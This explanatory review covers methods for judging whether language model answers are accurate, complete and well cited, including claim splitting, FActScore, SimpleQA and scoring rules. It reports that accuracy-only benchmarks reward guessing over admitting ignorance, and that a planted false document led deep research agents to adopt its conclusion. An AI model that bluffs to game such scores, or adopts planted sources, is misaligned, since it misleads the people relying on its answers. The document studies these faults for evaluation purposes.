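# Checking whether language model answers are accurate, complete and relevant, and whether their citations support them

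## What can be wrong with an answer and its references?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that replies to the text a person gives it. Many people now ask these models questions they once typed into a search engine, and many products built on the models include references in their replies, such as links, numbered notes or paper titles. In principle, a reader can use these references to check the answer. But the answer may still contain false statements, distort true ones or leave out what matters most to the person asking, and its references may lead to works that do not exist or are irrelevant to the point. Evaluators look for each of these faults separately because an answer can have one without having the others.

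How well an answer reads is a poor guide to whether it is accurate and well supported. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, point out that a generated answer about health can mix strong evidence, weak evidence and the model's own additions in one paragraph, so readers may judge it by its presentation. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people rate replies from four search engines that write their own answers. The replies that seemed more helpful often had inaccurate citations. Liu and colleagues guessed that this was because text copied closely from a web page is easy to cite correctly but often strays from the question.

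### Where answers and references come from

In the simplest case, a model consults no document and answers from the patterns its parameters acquired in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this produces plausible falsehoods. A model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as the spelling of common words, but some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's analysis predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer a confident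 answer to a hedged one, and training then rewards the confidence.

A reference consists almost entirely of arbitrary facts, such as a surname, a year and a title. When Kalai and his co-authors asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a plausible but wrong title.

Most current products therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds documents relevant to the question, the software adds their text to the model's input, and the model writes an answer that cites them. This helps, but the model can still draw on its memory. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran the same questions through one small open model with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of the internal computation between the two runs to find which parts led the model to add a citation. The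 decision to cite depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document, and it seemed to run in parallel with producing the answer rather than follow from it. A model can thus recall a fact from training and cite a document that happens to confirm it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) classes such a citation as correct but not faithful, because faithfulness requires that the model relied on the document. Whether larger models behave the same way is an open question. Models can also still invent references when they have retrieved documents. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models made up between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited, even though they had real search results.

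A *deep research agent* is a language model that searches and reads many sources and writes a cited report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the design to three actions: the agent searches the web, fetches pages, and stops when it has a pool of evidence to write from. Reconciling sources that differ is harder than finding any one fact. Many systems split the work among several agents, each a language model with its own role. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe a typical arrangement in which a searcher condenses the pages it finds, a researcher turns the condensed text into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. They compare the process to a game of telephone, since a qualification or a citation can be lost at any handover. In the three open-source systems they tested,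 the steps that condensed a single document made few mistakes, but almost every other step made many.

### An invented example

Suppose someone asks whether a certain drug is a good choice for preventing migraine. The drug, trial and references below are invented.

Source 1 is a report of a 12-week trial of 240 adults aged 18 to 65. Monthly migraine days fell by 1.8 on the drug and by 1.1 on placebo. Nine percent of the people taking the drug stopped because of nausea. A model answers the question in six sentences.

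| | Sentence of the answer | Reference given | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drug reduces migraine days in adults of all ages. | Source 1 | Too broad: the trial included nobody over 65 |
| 2 | It cut them by 1.8 days a month more than placebo did. | Source 1 | Wrong figure: the difference was 0.7 days |
| 3 | Regulators approved it in 2019. | Source 2 | True, but nothing in source 2 supports it |
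| 4 | A 2023 review agreed. | Source 3 | No such review exists |
| 5 | The word migraine comes from Greek. | None | True, but no help with the question |
| 6 | The trial lasted 12 weeks. | Source 1 | None |

Each sentence makes at least one *claim*, a statement that can be true or false. An *atomic claim* contains one piece of information, so a checker can judge it separately.

The sentences about age and about placebo are both *misrepresentations*, meaning that each has some basis in its source but changes the source's strength, scope or direction. The age sentence widens the scope. It may be true, since the drug might work just as well at 70, but a trial without older patients cannot show that. The placebo sentence inflates the strength of the result. In source 1, 1.8 days is the whole fall in the drug group. The placebo group also had a fall of 1.1 days, so the difference between the groups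 is only 0.7 days. A checker who only searched the source for 1.8 would find it and miss the error.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort faults like these into nine categories in *How Are Citations Wrong?* They first deliberately distorted correct citations, then compared the results with earlier lists of errors and looked for real cases in published papers. "Over-generalization" fits the age sentence, and "numeric error" is the closest match for the placebo sentence. The approval sentence is a case of "no evidence", because nothing in the cited work supports it. A related category, "partial evidence", applies when the source supports one part of a claim but leaves another part open.

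Their scheme covers only works that exist, so it doesn't cover the 2023 review. The review is a *fabricated reference*, a reference to a work or page that does not exist. Here the fabrication also makes the claim false, because the sentence is about the review itself. If the model had written "other studies found the same" and cited the same invented review, the claim might have been true.

The remaining faults concern the question more than the sources. A statement is *relevant* if it helps answer the question, which the origin of the word "migraine" does not. An answer's *completeness* is the share of the information needed for a good answer that it includes. Someone choosing a drug would want to know that about one in eleven patients stopped taking this one because of nausea. Even a careful check of each of the six sentences would miss this omission, because none of them mentions it.

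### True and supported are different things

A claim is *supported* when it appears in a given source or follows from it. This is separate from whether the claim is true, which depends on the world rather than the source. Much later work builds on the "according to" test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which deliberately leaves aside whether the source is right.

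The approval sentence in the example is true, but source 2 does not support it. A reader who opened that source would find nothing about regulators and might wrongly conclude that the model had made up the date.

The opposite case, a false claim with perfect support, is more dangerous because checking the citation makes the claim seem more credible. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes an example. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team posted two blog entries and two sham research papers about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had made up. By that April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing it as a rare condition and Google's Gemini was blaming it on blue light. A chatbot that cited one of the sham papers for those statements would have cited it accurately.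 Some human scientists also cited the papers, even though at least one included an explicit statement that it was made up.

A claim can match its cited source and still be false, because the source itself can be wrong. *DREAM* (2026) started with 15 pairs of claims, each made up of a true claim and a plausible false one, both with citations that supported them. As false claims replaced more of the true ones, a score that compared claims only with their cited sources did not change, but a score that also drew on outside knowledge fell as the errors increased. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added one credible-looking false document to the material available to deep research agents. On average, the share of reports that adopted its false conclusion rose from zero to 54.7%. Several of the models used in those agents had earlier judged the same documents misleading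 when the researchers gave them a search tool and asked them only to check the documents. These models could detect the falsehood but often failed to do so during a long research task.

Accuracy and citation support can also differ in ordinary use. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google and studied the generated summaries above the search results. A summary's accuracy, judged by physicians' criteria, was unrelated to how well its cited pages supported its statements.

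The word "hallucination" blurs the distinction because researchers disagree about what it covers. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in its input, while other researchers count every factual error as a hallucination. Under the *HalluLens* definition, a model whose training stopped in 2023 is not hallucinating if it answers at the end of 2024 that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics, even though the answer is wrong. It is hallucinating if a user asks where a particular document places the 2024 Games and it answers "Paris", the real host, when the document names Cape Town.

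Some evaluations record both properties for each claim. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), which tests answers about city neighbourhoods, sorts claims by whether they rest on the briefing text given to the model or on outside knowledge, and by whether they are correct. A single score for the whole answer would not distinguish misreading the number of restaurants in the brief from inventing a count of transit stations. The scheme treats the brief as correct, so a claim that faithfully copied an error from it would also count as correct.

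### Three questions about a reference

Peng and Feng ask separately whether a cited work exists, whether it supports the claim it is attached to, and whether it is good enough evidence for the reader's intended use.

In the example, the 2023 review does not exist. Source 2 exists but does not support the claim it is cited for. Source 1 exists and supports the sentence about the trial's length, but whether it is good enough evidence depends on the purpose. One 12-week trial may justify a statement about what happened over 12 weeks, but it is weak evidence for advising someone to take the drug for ten years, or for advising a 75-year-old patient to take it at all.

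A good result on one question does not guarantee a good result on the others. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of biomedical research agents, fewer than 1% of 4,863 citations were fabricated, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claims they accompanied. A reference can also exist and match its claim but still be bad evidence because the journal has retracted, or withdrawn, the paper. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025, and every tool included some of them in its overview of a topic without a warning.

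Models that do better on support can do worse on adequacy. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) graded 761,495 citations from ten models and found that the models most faithful to their sources tended to choose less suitable ones. One model seldom distorted a page but took nearly a third of its citations from blogs and social media, while another favoured official institutions but often misreported what they said. The study judged suitability by type of publication and subject, so a personal blog could be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. This measure is rough because weak and strong papers count as the same type of publication. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades the page itself, on criteria including accuracy, objectivity, freshness and accountability.

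### Putting numbers on the faults

*Factual precision* is the share of an answer's checked claims that the *knowledge source* supports. The knowledge source is the body of text an evaluation judges claims against, such as an encyclopedia, a set of papers or web search results. Factual precision depends heavily on which text is used. If each sentence of the example counts as one claim and source 1 is the only knowledge source, only the claim about the length of the trial is supported, so factual precision is one in six. Adding the regulators' records and a dictionary raises it to three in six for the same answer.

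Two further measures deal with the references. *Citation precision* is the share of an answer's citations that support the statements they are attached to. Of the example's five citations, only the one for the trial's length supports its statement, so precision is 20%. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's statements that are fully supported by the sources cited for them. In the example, this is one in six, or about 17%. In their 2023 audit of search engines, Liu and colleagues held that every statement about the outside world needs a citation, however obvious it seems, so under their rule the remark about Greek lowers recall. Excluding it would raise recall to one in five, or 20%.

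These three figures don't measure completeness. They would be the same if the model had replaced the remark about Greek with a true but unreferenced statement about the nausea, provided the knowledge source covered both. To measure completeness, someone must first write down what a good answer should contain, as physicians did for the health questions that Agnoli and colleagues used.

People can make all these judgments by hand, but slowly. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) recounts that much of the published work instead uses software to compare claims with their sources. An *entailment model* is trained to tell whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. Both make mistakes, so researchers score them against *gold labels*, which are verdicts they treat as correct. These verdicts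 usually come from people, who do not always agree.

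## How is an answer divided into claims that can be checked?

A checker who had to give the whole migraine answer one verdict would call it wrong, even though its sentence about the trial's length is accurate. Single sentences are often too coarse as well, because a sentence can contain one claim that is right and another that is wrong, and then neither "supported" nor "unsupported" fits it. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) had annotators divide 500 Chinese answers by hand, which produced 4,956 atomic claims from 2,484 factual sentences, or about two per sentence.

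Small claims are also easier to look up, because each search can cover a single fact. Most automatic evaluations therefore extract claims from an answer, find evidence for each and judge the claim against it, an approach that FActScore popularised in 2023. Splitting the same answer differently can change the final score a great deal, even if every later judgment is correct.

### From sentences to claims

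Software first splits the answer into sentences, then drops content that can't be checked, such as opinions and advice. Zhang and colleagues counted 258 opinions and 64 instructions among 2,907 sentences, but the share depends on the kind of text. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracted 0.03 checkable claims per sentence from short stories written by GPT-4 and 2.31 from its continuations of recent non-fiction books. Some sentences mix checkable and uncheckable content. In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", an example from Metropolitansky and Larson's *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), the numbers can be checked but "iconic" can't.

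The next step is to split each remaining sentence into atomic claims. Zhang and colleagues call a claim atomic if dividing it further would lose meaning. This definition is hard to apply because it is unclear where splitting should stop. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It contains one claim about each state, but they show that it could be split further, into claims as basic as "California exists".

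The last task is to add any names, dates and conditions that a claim needs from the surrounding text, so that someone can check it without reading the answer. Researchers call this *decontextualization*. Some systems do it before or while splitting the answer into claims.

In the migraine example, sentence 1, "The drug reduces migraine days in adults of all ages", can be checked once the drug's name is filled in from the question. Sentence 2, "It cut them by 1.8 days a month more than placebo did", needs more changes. "It" becomes the drug's name and "them" becomes "migraine days". The figure also comes from one particular trial, which sentence 2 does not mention. The clues to this are the reference to source 1 and sentence 6, but an extractor may remove the reference before it starts, and one that looks only at nearby text will miss sentence 6.

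There remains the choice of where to cut. The table shows three possibilities, with source 1 as the only knowledge source.

| Way of cutting | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| As finely as possible | The drug reduces migraine days (yes). It does so in adults of all ages (no). | Migraine days fell by 1.8 a month on the drug (yes). They fell more than on placebo (yes). | 3 of 4 |
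| One claim with all its conditions | The whole sentence (no) | The whole sentence (no) | 0 of 2 |
| A core fact with separate conditions | Core: the drug reduces migraine days (yes). Condition: adults of all ages (no). | Core: migraine days fell by 1.8 a month on the drug (yes). Condition: 1.8 is the gap from placebo (no). | 2 of 4 |

The same two sentences score 75%, 0% or 50%, depending on how they are divided into claims. Dividing them finely distorts the result most for sentence 2, which is false because it attaches the figure of 1.8 to the comparison with placebo. Each half of the sentence is true on its own, so checking the halves separately misses the error.

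### How the main designs differ

**VeriScore** extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, and includes the details of time, place or identity needed to pick it out. Song and colleagues built it because earlier methods treated every statement as checkable. One of those methods, SAFE, produced claims such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". VeriScore's extraction model is given up to three sentences before the one it is working on and one after, so it can replace pronouns while extracting claims. Three raters judged whether VeriScore's or SAFE's lists had more checkable and less uncheckable content, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments.

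VeriScore is slow, however. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VERIFASTSCORE* that a typical answer of 14 sentences takes 14 extraction calls, 23 web searches and 23 verification calls, or about 100 seconds. Their faster method, **VeriFastScore**, searches the web with the answer's own sentences, then gives the answer and all the results to one small model, which lists the claims and judges them in a single call. They trained that model on VeriScore's output. VeriFastScore ran 6.6 times faster, and its scores for individual answers had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It matched VeriScore less well on individual claims, missing 15% of VeriScore's claims and giving another 18% a different verdict. It may therefore be good enough for ranking models, where the correlation was 0.94, but it is less reliable for finding the errors in one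 answer. The test compared it with VeriScore rather than human judgment, so it could not reveal any mistakes that both methods make.

**Claimify**, a system by Metropolitansky and Larson, adds a step for handling ambiguity. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the surrounding text makes the meaning clear, Claimify rewrites the sentence before splitting it. If not, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It also puts inferred details in square brackets so that readers can see which words were not in the answer.

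The two researchers compared Claimify with other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. For Claimify and VeriScore, 99% of the claims followed from the original text, against 97% for SAFE. Claimify captured 88% of the checkable pieces of information, SAFE 87% and VeriScore only 56%. However, SAFE also included about three-quarters of the uncheckable material. The exact margins deserve some caution because a language model identified and counted the pieces, and Claimify's designers chose the criteria. Still, the gap of about 30 points between Claimify and VeriScore is hard to attribute to the counting method.

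Too much context can make a claim hard to check, as can too little. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) describes a hypothetical answer that credits Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A page about someone else with that name could seem to support the claim that "Ann Jansson" won the medal. Adding the footballer's birth date and club would prevent this, but few pages that mention Jansson give those details, so a true claim might then seem unsupported. A **molecular fact** contains enough to identify what the claim is about and as little else as possible. If several versions of a claim identify its subject, the best is the one that the most documents would support.

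To produce molecular facts, a model first checks whether it has information about several people or places with the same name, and then adds one distinguishing detail. Gunjal and Durrett tried this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. The checker's accuracy rose from 69% with bare atomic claims to 75% with molecular facts. A simpler instruction to add context raised accuracy slightly more, to 76%, but tended to add more than necessary. Even with molecular facts, the checker judged only 39% of the unsupported claims correctly, up from 22%. In a separate experiment, the two simpler ways of adding context put unnecessary details into 1.7% and 9.6% of claims, and each such detail could make a sound claim fail the check. Metropolitansky and Larson object that producing molecular facts relies on the model's memory to tell namesakes apart, which can introduce errors.

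**TriQua** (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates a core fact from its conditions, as in the last row of the table above. It stores the core fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, "has population of", and 64.5 million. It attaches the conditions as labelled qualifiers, here the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments. The checker assesses the core fact and its qualifiers together and marks the part that is wrong, so an incorrect year loses one point but the population figure still gets credit.

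When run with one large open model on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua gave scores that differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. Without partial credit, TriQua's error rose to 9.2 points, so partial credit seems to account for its advantage over VeriScore. But the human scores were also the share of atomic facts that were supported, which may favour any system that counts small pieces.

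### How well do models split text?

Early results were poor. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 three worked examples each and compared the models' claims with the annotators'. The best model scored about 44% on F1, a measure that combines the share of the model's claims that match the annotators' with the share of the annotators' claims that the model found. A model trained on the annotators' work reached 66%. The researchers matched claims by similarity of wording, so a sensible split that differed from the annotators' could count as a failure.

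Models now rarely misstate an answer when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 extracted claims and found one that misreported the original answer and 13 that made no sense on their own. But splitting the same answer again can produce different claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on each answer and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

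There is also no agreed number of claims that a text should yield. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a splitter by rewarding it when its claims led a separate checker to the right verdict and when they met a list of quality criteria. Averaged over six test settings, it produced 8.1 claims per text, and the checker scored 71.8 out of 100. FActScore's prompt produced 22.9 claims and a score of 65.5. A system that produced only 1.7 claims scored about 65.9, but it used different models, which makes the comparison less clear. *CREDENCE* (2026) instead sets formal limits on splitting in advance.

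### How splitting distorts a score

Leaving a qualifier out of a claim can reverse its verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, who supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that Smith opposes regulation of AI and mark the claim false. To measure how often this happens, they wrote a second version of each claim with all the missing context restored, then searched for evidence for both versions. With Google as the search engine, the two versions received different verdicts for between 11.5% and 13% of claims, depending on the extractor, and Claimify had the lowest rate.

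Splitting an answer into claims can also lose the links between facts. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took summaries of books and television episodes and had a model retell the same events in a different order. In one story, Mike's violence leads to a breakup, after which Amy goes out with John. If the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence, even though every event is still true. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, FActScore scored 50.5 at telling the honest versions from the misleading ones. The same model scored only 64.2 when it read each text whole. A method that also checked the order of events beat the other claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. The splitter of Magomere and colleagues addresses the problem earlier, by listing causal, temporal and other relations before it splits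 the text.

Trivial claims push scores up. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect factual precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could score above 80% while conveying almost nothing. To correct for this, they weight each claim by −log *p*, where *p* is an entailment model's estimate of the probability that the claim is true given only bland facts such as "this person exists". A near-certain claim with *p* = 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and a surprising one with *p* = 0.05 gets a weight of 3. The program then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim follows from another, and sends only that set to the checker.

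Ordinary answers get some of the same benefit, even when nobody is trying to cheat. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out claims irrelevant to the question, factual precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied requests. The true effect is probably smaller, because only 55% of the removed claims were judged irrelevant in a human check.

A false claim that the extractor skips is not counted. For example, a cautious extractor could drop sentence 4 of the migraine answer, "A 2023 review agreed", because it does not specify what the review agreed with. Factual precision would then rise from one in six to one in five, and the invented review would go undetected. VeriScore's low coverage in the Copilot test makes this a practical concern. The score covers only the extracted claims, and the skipped statements could be better or worse.

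### Judging whole sentences in context

These problems have led some researchers to ask whether splitting is worthwhile. Liu and colleagues tested TriQua and two other splitting methods on short, difficult claims supplied with evidence. A model that read each claim whole did better than all three. With one model as the checker, checking whole claims gave an F1 score of 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua and 83.6 for VeriScore. With another model, the scores were 87.6, 83.5 and 82.5, in the same order.

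Part of the reason is that wrong rejections add up, because the usual rule accepts a sentence only if every claim drawn from it passes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject a true sentence split into five claims about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). TriQua's errors fit this pattern, since most of its shortfall came from rejecting claims that the evidence supported.

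The test suited judging claims whole, because nobody had to search for evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the news article passages relevant to each one. Splitting helped when the model received each small claim with its own passages. When it received the same full set of evidence with every claim, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. Most automatic systems have no annotator to choose the passages, so they may not get this benefit.

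Judging whole sentences has its own drawback: the verdict doesn't show which part of a sentence is wrong. A reader who sees "unsupported" for sentence 1 can't tell whether the drug doesn't work or the trial just left out older people. Factual precision also becomes a cruder measure, because a sentence with nine correct details and one wrong year scores the same as one that is entirely made up.

A compromise is to split the sentence but judge the pieces in context. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) credits a version of this idea to Wanner and colleagues (2025). Its own method breaks a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, finds passages for each part, and then scores those passages against the full claim. For sentence 2, the searches would find the fall of 1.8 days on the drug and the fall of 1.1 on placebo, which contradict the full sentence. The method can still fail when a passage supports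 the claim but a condition elsewhere in the source means the claim doesn't hold.

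## How is a claim judged true or false?

A claim is easiest to judge when the question has one short answer that the evaluator already knows, because the checker only has to compare two short texts. There is no such reference to compare a long answer with, so the checker must look for evidence, and its verdict depends on where it looks and how much of each source it reads.

### Questions with one reference answer

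*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, but they could ask in which city the couple met. A second person answered each question independently, and the team kept the question only if the two answers matched. The writers also had to discard a question if four responses from OpenAI's models were all correct, so low scores are partly a result of the design. After a third person answered a sample of 1,000 questions, the team estimated that about 3% of the questions in the set were still faulty.

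A language model grades each response by comparing it with the reference answer. For example, when the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Label | Rule | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it | Weghorst, with the minutes of the goals |
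| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively | Weghorst, and possibly van Dijk as well |
| Not attempted | Lacks the full reference answer but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know" |

The grading model is usually reliable on answers this short. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades. To find harder cases for *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had the grader mark each response ten times, then read the responses whose marks varied most. One of these responses answered a question about how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200, and the response gave three a minute, or 180 an hour. To settle such cases, the researchers gave numerical questions an explicit range of acceptable answers. That change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4.

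They also cut the set to 1,000 questions. The original set had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and others on which reputable sources disagreed. Finally, they dropped questions that every leading model they tried could answer. A score on such a test is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor measure of how often a model is wrong on the questions people usually ask.

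### How scoring can reward a guess

Accuracy, the percentage of all questions answered correctly, is the simplest score and the one that encourages guessing. The first two rows below come from an example that Kalai and colleagues use to make this point, and the other two come from the original SimpleQA results. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | F-score | Right minus wrong |
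|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 30 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |

By accuracy, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The F-score, which Wei and colleagues also report, is a partial remedy. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions attempted. If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *a* is the share attempted, the F-score equals 2*c* / (1 + *a*). Attempting fewer questions makes the denominator smaller, so a model scores higher if it declines a question than if it answers wrongly. But a guess still raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the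 current F-score. A model with an F-score of 35% gains from any guess it is more than 17.5% sure of. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and the table shows this effect, with GPT-4o still ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet despite many more errors.

Charging a penalty for wrong answers removes the loophole. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, stating it in the question, and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each error. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. A model with probability *q* of being right then gains, on average,

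*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

by answering, and this is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of one point, 75% means three and 90% means nine. Few tests work this way. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Models adjust to a stated penalty for errors, but not enough. In an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the SimpleQA questions under several stated scoring rules. All four declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. Yet when each error lost three or nine points, they all scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. A limitation of such tests is that real users rarely say how much an error would harm them.

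Some evaluators want to measure a model's knowledge independently of its willingness to guess. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 used to decline 82% of the 1,000 questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Refusals fell from 15% of questions on average to under 1%. The resulting scores are a fairer comparison of what models can recall, but they no longer show whether a model admits ignorance when it hasn't been told that it can guess without penalty.

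### Where short-answer scores stand

The best model in the original 2024 results, o1-preview, answered 42.7% of SimpleQA correctly. Gemini 3 Pro reached 71% in the later experiment with stated penalties. Artificial Analysis has tested more recent models on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a different test that covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, which implies it got about 12% wrong and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered.

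The same test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. The figures above imply a rate of about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2, so when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but the tiny model LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model knows a lot. A model's score on the test can also improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 gained seven points on AA-Omniscience over its predecessor, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when unsure.

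*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that hedging is a weak sign that a model's answer is wrong. Models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Of the answers without a hedge, 40.2% were wrong. Hedging scored 0.56 for separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### From one answer to many claims

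For a long answer, the checker replaces the reference answer with a knowledge source and judges each claim against it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, gave the standard formula. If *A* is the list of atomic claims in an answer *y*, and *C* is the knowledge source, the factual precision of the answer is

*f*(*y*) = (1 / |*A*|) × Σ [*C* supports *a*]

where |*A*| is the number of claims, the sum runs over every claim *a* in the list, and the bracket equals 1 if *C* supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. Refusals don't count for or against it.

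The formula rests on three assumptions:

- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the knowledge source supports a claim.
- Every claim matters equally.
- The passages in the knowledge source do not conflict or overlap.

Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies, with Wikipedia as the knowledge source, because these fit the assumptions fairly well. Medical answers fit less well. In the migraine example, the length of the trial counts as much as the size of the benefit, though a patient cares far more about the benefit. A second trial with a different result would break the last assumption too.

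Suppose the knowledge source for the migraine answer consists of source 1, the regulators' records, a dictionary and an index of medical reviews. As before, each sentence counts as one claim.

| | Claim | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works in adults of all ages | The trial included nobody over 65 | Not supported |
| 2 | 1.8 days a month better than placebo | The difference was 0.7 days | Not supported |
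| 3 | Approved in 2019 | The regulators' records agree | Supported |
| 4 | A 2023 review agreed | No such review in the index | Not supported |
| 5 | "Migraine" comes from Greek | Irrelevant to the question | Set aside |
| 6 | The trial lasted 12 weeks | Source 1 agrees | Supported |

Factual precision is two out of five, or 40%. Counting the remark about Greek as a supported claim would raise it to three out of six, or 50%. Counting it as a failure would lower it to two out of six, or 33%.

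Whether irrelevant claims count as failures made a real difference to the scores in the 2023 study. Freelance annotators corrected machine-made lists of claims from biographies of 183 people, and other annotators checked each claim against the English Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Factual precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. All three systems are now several generations old. The annotators marked some claims as irrelevant, and the published percentages work out only if those claims are counted as failures. Excluding them would raise the scores to roughly 49%, 65% and 85%. PerplexityAI gains most because it often copied irrelevant material from its search results.

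Precision was much lower for obscure people (ChatGPT's fell from 80% to 16%). Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the start, a pattern that tests with short answers can't reveal. A model can improve its FActScore by writing less, so some later measures, such as F1@K, also reward the number of supported facts in an answer.

### SAFE: searching the web for each claim

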